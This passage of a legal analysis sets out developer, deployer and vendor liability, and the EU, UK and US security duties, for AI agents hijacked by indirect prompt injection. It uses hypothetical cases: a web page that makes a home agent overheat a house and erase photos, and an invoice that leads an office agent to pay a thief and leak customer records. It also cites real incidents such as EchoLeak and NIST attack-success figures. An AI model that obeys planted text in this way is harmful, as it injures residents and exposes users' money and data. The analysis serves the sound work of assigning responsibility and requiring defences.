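Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* adds that courts could infer a defect from some incidents, which might spare the burned resident a long dispute between experts. The bill would limit a developer's strict liability if a deployer had made a major unauthorised change. According to the National Law Review, deployers could be liable for such changes or for misuse,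 but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

The bill has made little visible progress. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws on 3 August. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

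### Why the firm in the invoice case gains little

Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. The burned resident can claim medical costs and compensation for pain. The erased photographs raise the same doubts about data and market value as in negligence.

The firm's losses are almost entirely financial. Negligence law sometimes allows recovery for purely financial losses, but Herbosch notes that courts consistently bar it in product liability. That rules out recovering the $48,000 payment and probably all of the $240,000 spent on the leak. The firm could argue that the thief's text damaged its ledgers, which are separate from the agent. Even if that argument succeeds, the firm recovers $12,000, or 4% of its $300,000 loss.

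The customers whose records leaked had no contract with the seller where they could have negotiated over financial risks, but their product claims are also in doubt unless the leak injured them or damaged their property. Product liability therefore gives companies a stronger reason to limit a home agent's control over heating than an office agent's access to money and records, even though a thief has far more to gain from the office agent.

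## Whether a manipulable agent is a defective product in the EU and the UK

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the EU has legislated that it is. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive (PLD), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective software, including AI systems. It also does not reduce their liability when a criminal contributed to the harm. Both rules help the burned resident in the household case. They do little for the firm in the invoice case, because the PLD compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm.

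### Software as a product

Article 4(1) of the PLD includes software in its definition of a product. The directive's recitals help courts interpret its articles but do not create rules themselves. According to Recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. A manufacturer therefore cannot argue, as it might in the United States, that an agent running on its own servers is only a service.

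The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The web page that hijacks the home agent is information, so the PLD does not make the page's author liable as a manufacturer, but the agent is still software.

Many agents depend on a model that runs on another company's servers. Article 4(3) defines "related services" as digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions, and Article 4(4) counts them as components. Recital 17 gives the examples of a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature and a voice assistant that controls other products, both of which resemble the home agent.

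Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares an agent's code is not liable, but a company that builds the same code into a paid home agent is liable for defects in that code. The exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for anything other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

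It is less clear whether the exclusion covers software that a company gives away to promote its business. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, suspects that it would not cover a free tool on a company's website, because the business connection matters more than the price. The same doubt applies to AI models that companies release for anyone to download.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

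Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The court asks what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the victim expected. It must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7(2) lists several that matter for agents:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale
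- the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it
- safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements
- when the product left the manufacturer's control

The cybersecurity requirements include those of the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties took effect in September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

Article 4(5) of the PLD treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates. So if a home agent sold in 2027 still receives updates in 2029, a court could probably judge it by what people were entitled to expect in 2029. Although the PLD does not oblige anyone to issue updates, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the agent was safe on the day of sale if it later became unsafe because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary security update.

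Under Recital 32 of the PLD, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. But a successful attack does not prove a defect. The resident would argue that people are entitled to expect that no web page can make their heating burn them. Unlike many American states, the PLD does not formally require the resident to present a safer design, but showing that a cheap temperature limit was available would be persuasive evidence.

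A warning would help the manufacturer less than it would in the United States. According to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under Article 7(3), however, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the resident could not win just by showing that another company's model resists more attacks.

### When a criminal exploits the weakness

Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer's liability is "not reduced or disallowed" where a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability, which describes indirect prompt injection well. The EU's original 1985 directive already had the basic rule. The PLD extends it to all software and makes clear that it applies when the third party is an attacker.

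Suppose the resident's injuries cost €100,000 and a court considers the attacker 70% responsible. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer would owe €30,000. Under Article 13(1), it would owe the whole €100,000. It could try to recover some of this from the attacker, but would probably never find them.

The rule applies only if the agent was defective. Recital 55 refers to a vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which implies that not every vulnerability does so. The manufacturer would therefore mainly argue that the agent was not defective, since blaming the attacker will not help once the resident has proved a defect.

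Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by failing to install a security update. A consumer who ignored such an update might receive less for the erased photographs. If the burned resident is someone else in the household, the consumer's carelessness normally counts as another third party's act, so the resident could claim the full amount, though national law might let the manufacturer seek a contribution from the consumer.

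### What the resident must prove

Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The burn is easy to prove, but proving the defect and the causal link may depend on records of what the agent read and which commands it issued, and the resident is unlikely to have them.

Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets and order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. In the household case, the resident could ask for the agent's logs and the results of the manufacturer's prompt injection tests.

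This duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the resident sues only the integrator and the model vendor has the logs, national law decides whether the vendor must hand them over, which is a good reason to sue both.

Article 10 also allows the court to presume a defect or a causal link in the following situations. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example in the household case |
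|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The manufacturer withholds the agent's logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The agent lacks a security measure that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The agent overheats the home while comparing electricity tariffs |
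| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The agent can set dangerous temperatures, and someone is burned |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The resident cannot explain how the model processed the hidden text |

The parties would probably dispute whether the malfunction was obvious. The manufacturer would also say that an attack is not an ordinary circumstance, but the directive requires only either foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances, and browsing the web is a foreseeable use of the agent. The resident might find it harder to rule out that a family member asked for the high temperature.

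If the malfunction is not obvious enough, the claimant can instead invoke the presumption for excessively difficult cases. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics. They must still show that a defect is likely, so the presumption lowers the standard of proof without reversing the burden.

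The European Justice Forum, a business group worried about how courts will apply these rules, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the required difficulty of proof in less demanding terms than the PLD, and questions whether the PLD allows this.

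### A known weakness that nobody can cure

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This means the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whether or not the manufacturer had it.

This defence should usually fail for prompt injection, because it depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. Security agencies and vendors have written openly about the weakness, so a manufacturer that sells a home agent in December 2026 cannot plausibly claim that nobody could have discovered it.

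The manufacturer might describe the defect more narrowly, as the agent's response to one hidden sentence that nobody had seen before. Courts have rejected similar arguments under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to find the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton of the English High Court held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if the producer could not detect it in an individual product. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had similarly rejected the defence in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle.

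The defence could still succeed if the attack was of a completely new kind. But recital 52 refers to knowledge during the whole period the product was within the manufacturer's control, so the defence would be much weaker if the attack became public while the manufacturer could still update the agent. Some countries also restrict the defence, and according to Reed Smith, Finland does not allow it at all.

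The lack of a cure may matter more to whether the agent was defective. The manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible. Burton rejected this kind of argument, and held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood even if the producers could not have avoided the risk. But in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another High Court judge thought that a court could consider how easily the producer could have made the product safer.

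German law offers a possible compromise. In a 2009 case about car airbags, the Federal Court of Justice held that if design cannot remove a danger, the court should ask whether the manufacturer may sell the product at all. The answer depends on the size and likelihood of the risk and on the product's benefits.

For the home agent, the impossibility argument is weak under any of these approaches. A temperature limit and a recovery period for deleted files would have prevented the harm, even if the model remained just as easy to manipulate. The argument would be stronger if preventing the harm required removing the feature people buy the agent for.

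### Which companies are liable

The PLD can make several companies liable for the same agent.

| Party | When it is liable | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | It makes the defective agent or sells it under its own name | Articles 4(10) and 8(1)(a) |
| Model vendor | The model is itself defective and makes the agent defective | Article 8(1)(b) |
| Deployer or another company | It substantially modifies the agent outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | Article 8(2) |
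| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Article 8(1)(c) |
| Distributor | The victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | Article 8(3) |
| Online platform | The same rule applies as for a distributor, if an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader it controls, supplied the agent | Article 8(4) |

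The integrator is the most obvious defendant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that buys an agent and resells it under its own brand is in the same position.

The model vendor has a useful defence under Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component manufacturer if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. In the household case, the vendor would again blame the missing temperature limit. This defence would be weaker if the vendor had marketed the model for controlling home devices and the model was unusually easy to hijack.

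A deployer does not become a manufacturer just by using an agent. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to prepare letters to clients. But a hotel that built its own agent to control the heating in guests' rooms could be liable as a manufacturer, because Article 4(10) includes companies that develop a product for their own use.

If the hotel bought the agent and removed its temperature limit, it might have made a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they do not, Article 4(18) requires that the modification increase or otherwise change the hazard, and that it also change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee. The hotel would not automatically be liable, because it could argue that it changed only the hazard. A consumer who connects an agent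 to the heating at home does not become a manufacturer, because they are not acting commercially.

The rule on importers may help if the manufacturer is American, but there may be no importer if consumers buy the agent directly from the manufacturer's website. Unless the manufacturer has appointed an authorised representative, the resident might then have to sue the manufacturer and enforce the judgment abroad.

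If both the integrator and the vendor are liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly liable, so the resident can collect the full amount from either. The company that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. A small software company can ask an integrator to waive this right, and Article 12(2) makes the waiver effective. The waiver doesn't affect the resident's claim. Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from using its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

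### Which losses the directive covers

The PLD gives almost opposite results in the two cases.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's burn | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| The erased photographs | Yes, if the family did not use them professionally | Article 6(1)(c) covers the destruction of private data |
| The $48,000 payment | No | The loss is purely financial |
| The $240,000 response to the leak | No | The loss is purely financial |
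| The $12,000 to restore the ledgers | No | The firm used the data professionally |

The family's claim for the photographs is clearly stronger under the PLD than under American law, where it is uncertain whether data counts as property. The PLD covers the cost of recovering deleted data, and the old €500 threshold for property damage has gone, as Januschewsky notes. But the family would have no material loss if it could restore the photographs from a backup for free.

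Even if the photographs are permanently lost, their market value is close to nothing. Under Article 6(2), the family could be compensated for non-material losses such as distress only as far as national law allows. The family also could not claim for any photographs that a parent used for work. The directive is stricter here than for physical property, which it covers if the owner used it for both work and private life.

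The firm in the invoice case can recover none of its $300,000 under the PLD because Article 5(1) gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, not companies. A self-employed bookkeeper would qualify as a natural person but still could not recover the stolen money or the cost of restoring professional records.

The customers whose records leaked are natural persons, but recitals 20 and 24 distinguish leaks and privacy violations from the destruction of data. A customer might have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but would still have to persuade the court that exposing financial records is a safety failure. Most customers would do better under data protection law, which the PLD leaves unaffected. The PLD also preserves claims in contract and negligence.

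### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did. Companies could have relied on these rules as claimants, so the rules might have helped the firm in the invoice case prove that the integrator's carelessness caused its loss. The firm would still have needed a right under national law to recover financial losses.

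The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for victims, because the Act regulates companies but gives victims no general right to compensation.

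### When the new rules apply

As first published, the PLD applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to cover those placed before that date. Read literally, neither covered a product placed on the market on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, closed this gap by changing the PLD's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

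Each member state must also transpose the PLD into national law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had draft legislation. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament adopted its law on 8 October and Germany published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. At least four states were therefore ready by early December, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

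If a state misses the deadline, a resident cannot rely on the PLD alone to sue a private company, because the EU's highest court held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private parties. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the PLD as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

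The 1985 directive still governs older products. It is much less useful in a claim over a hijacked agent, because lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that is not part of a physical product. It also lacks the PLD's rules on disclosure and presumptions.

An older agent may come under the PLD if its manufacturer substantially modifies it. A routine update does not meet this requirement, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that any substantial modification or update might be enough. Giving control of the heating to an agent that previously only answered questions would probably be a substantial modification, unless the original risk assessment had foreseen it. Replacing the agent's model with one that resists attacks better probably would not, if the agent's functions and risks otherwise stayed the same.

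### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has not adopted the PLD and still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive and defines a product as "any goods or electricity". English courts have generally not treated software as goods unless the seller supplies it on something physical, such as a disk. The Act therefore probably does not cover a home agent that the consumer downloads or uses online. If the manufacturer sold the same agent inside a thermostat, the resident could argue that the thermostat was defective.

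The Act's test of defect is similar to the EU's and depends on the safety that "persons generally are entitled to expect". The Act also has a state-of-the-art defence, which applies if a producer of similar products could not be expected to have discovered the defect. This wording is slightly more favourable to manufacturers than the EU's, but the defence should still fail for a weakness as well known as prompt injection.

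The Act covers personal injury, and damage to private property if the damage exceeds £275. It has no separate category for lost data, so a claim for the photographs is doubtful. The consumer might instead use section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which applies when digital content supplied under a contract damages the consumer's device or other digital content. But the consumer must show that reasonable care would have prevented the damage, and the manufacturer could argue that the agent is a service rather than digital content.

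The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Unless Parliament changes the Act, someone harmed by a downloaded agent will usually have to prove negligence.

Northern Ireland is an exception because it must implement the PLD by 9 December 2026 even though it is not in the EU, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. Once it does, a Belfast resident harmed by a downloaded agent could have a strict liability claim, while a Liverpool resident who suffered the same harm would not.

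## Security duties under cybersecurity and data protection law

Most of the loss in the invoice case comes from the leaked customer records, which product liability law barely covers but data protection law does. Data protection law is one of several sets of rules that require companies to secure software and data before anything goes wrong, so a regulator can fine a company that breaks them even if nobody has suffered harm. The fine goes to the state, so a victim needs a separate right to compensation.

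In the EU, a company's duties depend on its role. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind.

| EU regime | Who has duties | When it applies | Maximum fine | Right to compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Mainly manufacturers | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% | No |
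| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model vendors | Since 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), security duty | Companies that control or process personal data | Since May 2018 | €10 million or 2% | Yes |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and the limit is normally whichever figure is higher.

### What the CRA requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to products with digital elements, meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. For an agent, this is usually the integrator. A business or consumer that only uses the agent has no duties under the Act.

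The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and design the product to address them. Annex I lists the requirements, and although none of them mentions AI, several fit AI agents well.

| CRA requirement | Possible meaning for an agent |
|---|---|
| Protect data and commands from manipulation the user has not authorised | A web page cannot change the heating |
| Process only the data that the product's purpose requires | An agent that only pays suppliers cannot open customer records |
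| Limit attack surfaces | The agent reads outside material only when a task needs it |
| Reduce the impact of incidents | Deleted files stay recoverable |
| Record relevant internal activity | Logs show what the agent read before it acted |

The first requirement comes close to an express rule against indirect prompt injection. The heating controls received a command that the user never authorised, and it overheated the home. That remains true even if, as a manufacturer could argue, the planted text left the user's own command intact and only added another.

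The CRA requires an appropriate level of security, not a perfect one. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers cannot remove every risk, but they also cannot set the acceptable level by their own costs, commercial strategy or tolerance for risk. If the available measures do not deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

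This could be stricter than negligence, under which an integrator may omit a $50,000 measure that prevents only $10,800 a year in expected losses. Under the CRA, an integrator that cannot afford the measure might have to remove the agent's ability to pay new suppliers. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the CRA to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

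Warnings are a poor substitute for safe design under cybersecurity law too. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a manufacturer cannot use a vague disclaimer to shift an unresolved design problem to the customer.

Web browsers and general-purpose smart home assistants are on the CRA's list of "important products". The home agent, or a browser with a built-in agent such as OpenAI's Atlas, would probably need a stricter assessment before sale. Manufacturers can generally do this assessment themselves only if they follow technical standards that the EU has formally recognised. The EU had recognised none for the CRA by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Without such standards, an outside body usually has to take part in the assessment.

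### Agents that run in the cloud

The CRA covers products, not online services. Orrick explains that it covers software only if users download, install or otherwise receive it and operate it on their side. An agent that people use only through a website therefore usually falls outside the CRA.

If the user does receive a product, such as an app, the CRA also covers software on a remote server that meets three conditions:

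1. It processes data at a distance from the user.
2. The product could not perform one of its functions without it.
3. The manufacturer developed it, or had another company build it specially.

It does not matter who operates the server. The results for some typical agents would be as follows.

| Agent | Does the CRA cover the remote part? |
|---|---|
| An accounts agent that the firm opens on the integrator's website | No, because the firm receives no software |
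| A home agent with an app, whose own software runs on a rented server | Yes |
| The same home agent, using another company's model over the internet | Yes for the agent's own software, but the model counts only as a third-party component |
| A browser whose maker also developed the agent and the model | Yes, probably including the model |

An integrator that rents a model still has to deal with the model's weaknesses. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* (2026), an earlier version of the July text, gives the example of a bank that adds another company's customer support chat to its app. The bank must check the chat service's security and consider whether attackers could use it to send malicious content. It should also isolate the chat from the main banking functions. An integrator could similarly ask the model vendor for prompt injection test results and limit what a manipulated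 model can do. The vendor may have no CRA duties if it supplies the model only as an online service.

If an integrator offers the same agent through an app and a website, the CRA may protect only the customers who install the app. Cloud providers may instead have duties under the NIS 2 Directive, another EU cybersecurity law, but it mainly covers how larger organisations manage risks to their own systems and services.

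### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will bar manufacturers from selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and treats it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions.

A model's tendency to obey planted text easily meets the first definition. Every current model has this weakness to some degree, so if it also counted as exploitable in every product, no company could lawfully sell an agent.

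On a more workable reading, a product has an exploitable vulnerability if planted text can lead it to take a harmful action. The home agent has one if a web page can make it set a dangerous temperature, but not if ordinary software caps the temperature. This reading fits the CRA's wording, because the definitions refer to weaknesses of the product and manufacturers apply the requirements based on a risk assessment.

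Security companies already treat some prompt injection flaws as software vulnerabilities. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft listed the flaw in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and fixed it on its own servers. The fix blocked that attack, but language models in general remained open to manipulation.

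The CRA requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years after sale. For an agent, the remedy might be extra training, a filter or fewer permissions. Removing a permission is usually the most reliable.

### Reporting an attack

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event. One is a vulnerability that a malicious actor has actually exploited, and the other is a severe incident that affects the product's security. The duty includes products that were already on sale, as SCHUTZWERK points out. The manufacturer reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three stages:

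1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

The reporting period starts once an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that the event has occurred. A published attack method does not start it if nobody has observed a real attack. For example, the successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition would not have been reportable because the participants had permission to test the agents.

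If the firm in the invoice case had installed the agent's software, the CRA would apply. Once the firm told the integrator about the attack and the integrator confirmed it, the integrator would have to report the attack. Even if the integrator denied that the agent had a vulnerability, the leak would probably be a severe incident, because it affected the product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. The integrator would also have to inform affected users. The firm has no duty to report under the CRA but may do so voluntarily.

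The number of reports a series of attacks would require is less clear. A single report might cover every later attack if the model's general weakness counted as one vulnerability, but manufacturers would have to report constantly if each new wording of an attack counted as a separate one. Treating each route to a harmful action as a vulnerability avoids both results.

### The AI Act's rule on manipulated inputs

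Article 15 of the AI Act deals with attacks on AI more directly than the CRA does. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". An instruction hidden in an invoice fits this description, although the phrase originally referred mainly to inputs such as altered images.

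However, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which include systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The CV-screening tool that David C describes would qualify, so its provider would have to guard against candidates who hide instructions in their CVs. Paying invoices is not a listed use.

DLA Piper (2026) notes that organisations often ask whether general assistants such as ChatGPT are high-risk just because someone could use them for a listed purpose. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines about this until July 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

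The other group includes AI used as a safety component in certain products that need an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes AI that a product uses only for convenience or automation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A home agent built into a gas boiler might be high-risk, because gas appliances normally need an outside assessment. A general-purpose agent that a consumer connects to electric heating probably would not be.

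The same amendment postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components, because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems on the market before those dates generally do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly.

A manufacturer can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the CRA. The product and the manufacturer's processes must meet Annex I of the CRA, and the declaration of conformity must show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer then does not have to prove the same point twice, but a declaration that does not cover manipulated inputs should not be enough. The manufacturer must also meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

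### Duties along the AI supply chain

For a high-risk agent, the integrator will usually be the provider and have the main responsibility for complying with Article 15. A deployer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

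A deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially or turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. For example, a company that adapts an office assistant to screen CVs takes on the provider's duties, and the assistant's original provider must give it documentation, technical access and information about known ways the system can fail. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and many providers will have good reason to do so.

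The provider of a high-risk agent must also have a written agreement with the model vendor covering the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. All these supply-chain and deployer duties start on the same postponed dates as Article 15.

Model vendors already have some separate duties under the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Vendors generally have to give integrators documentation about a model's abilities and limits, which should help integrators decide whether the model is safe enough to control payments.

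Article 55 of the AI Act places further duties on vendors of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Vendors must test these models against attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the computers that run them. The security duty mainly aims to prevent theft of the model or tampering with it, but an attacker can hijack an agent without touching the vendor's computers. The duty to test against attacks is more relevant, but it focuses on risks to society as a whole, such as help with biological weapons. A vendor could therefore comply with Article 55 and still supply a model that is fairly easy to trick into paying a false invoice.

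### The GDPR and the 3,000 leaked records

The GDPR applies to the leak whether or not the agent is high-risk, and whether it runs on the firm's computers or in the cloud. The firm is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the customers' data. An integrator that hosts the agent is usually a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, and the model vendor may also be a processor. An integrator that only sold software for the firm to run itself is normally neither a controller nor a processor.

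Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the GDPR. A controller or processor is not liable if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

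The EU's Court of Justice explained how these rules apply to an outsider's attack in case C-340/21, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and personal data on more than six million people appeared online. One of them sued for about €510. She feared that criminals might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. The Court made four points that matter for a hijacked agent:

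- A successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate.
- The controller must prove that its measures were appropriate.
- The controller cannot escape liability merely because a third party carried out the attack.
- A well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

The second point gives the customers a major advantage over claimants in negligence, who have to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. In the invoice case, the firm would have to explain why an agent that reads mail from strangers could also send out 3,000 customer records. The firm might show that the agent needed some records for bookkeeping, that it could normally open only a few at a time and that the attack got past a sensible limit. If the agent had permanent access to everything, the firm would probably lose, because paying a supplier rarely requires access to customer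 data.

The firm could still win by proving that its breach did not cause the damage. As in negligence, showing that no known defence stops every attack would not be enough.

The customers must also prove damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour. The Court of Justice held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse did not count as damage when apparently nobody had read the data. The customers in the invoice case have a stronger claim because a thief took their records.

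Individual awards may be small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can itself be damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. If all 3,000 customers received that much, the total would be €300,000. Many customers might never claim on their own, but a collective action could combine enough claims to make the total substantial.

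If the firm and the integrator are both responsible for the same damage, each owes the customers the full amount. The one that pays can recover the other's share. This right covers compensation paid to customers, but not the $240,000 the firm spent responding to the leak. The firm would need another claim, such as one in contract, to recover that money.

A data protection authority could separately fine the firm up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for poor security. The limit doubles if the authority finds a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, which include data security and using no more data than necessary. A small firm would normally face a much smaller fine. Authorities also fine processors. In March 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner fined the software supplier Advanced £3.07 million after a ransomware attack exposed the data of 79,404 people.

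The UK has its own version of the GDPR. English courts do not have to follow C-340/21, which was decided after Brexit, but may take it into account. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), about pension statements posted to old addresses, the Court of Appeal held that claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that a fear of misuse must be objectively well founded.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal data security law, so the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Poor security is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A false promise about security is deceptive, and the FTC alleged that kind of deception in the *Guess* case.

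In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times and stole payment card data. A federal appeals court held that the company could be responsible for foreseeable harm even though criminals caused it directly. Under both American and EU law, then, an attacker's crime does not automatically excuse poor security. The burden of proof differs, however, because the FTC must prove its case while an EU controller must defend its security measures.

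The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices, though a company that later breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an FTC order because it required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Stricter federal rules apply in some sectors, including health care and finance, and the financial rules also cover tax preparers.

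State law fills part of the gap. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable safeguards for residents' private information, but only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. California lets consumers sue over certain data breaches caused by a failure to maintain reasonable security, and claim $107 to $799 each per incident without proving financial loss. A breach affecting 3,000 Californian customers could lead to total claims of $321,000 to about $2.4 million.

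That claim could fail for several reasons. The California law mainly covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or very large amounts of consumer data, so a small firm may be exempt. The records must also contain certain unencrypted information, such as a name with a social security number. The firm might also argue that the agent had permission to open the records, as the thief could under the CFAA, but the firm never authorised the thief to see them.

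The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance on agent security, but private companies generally do not have to follow it. In January 2025, its AI institute showed that standard tests can understate how vulnerable an agent is. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

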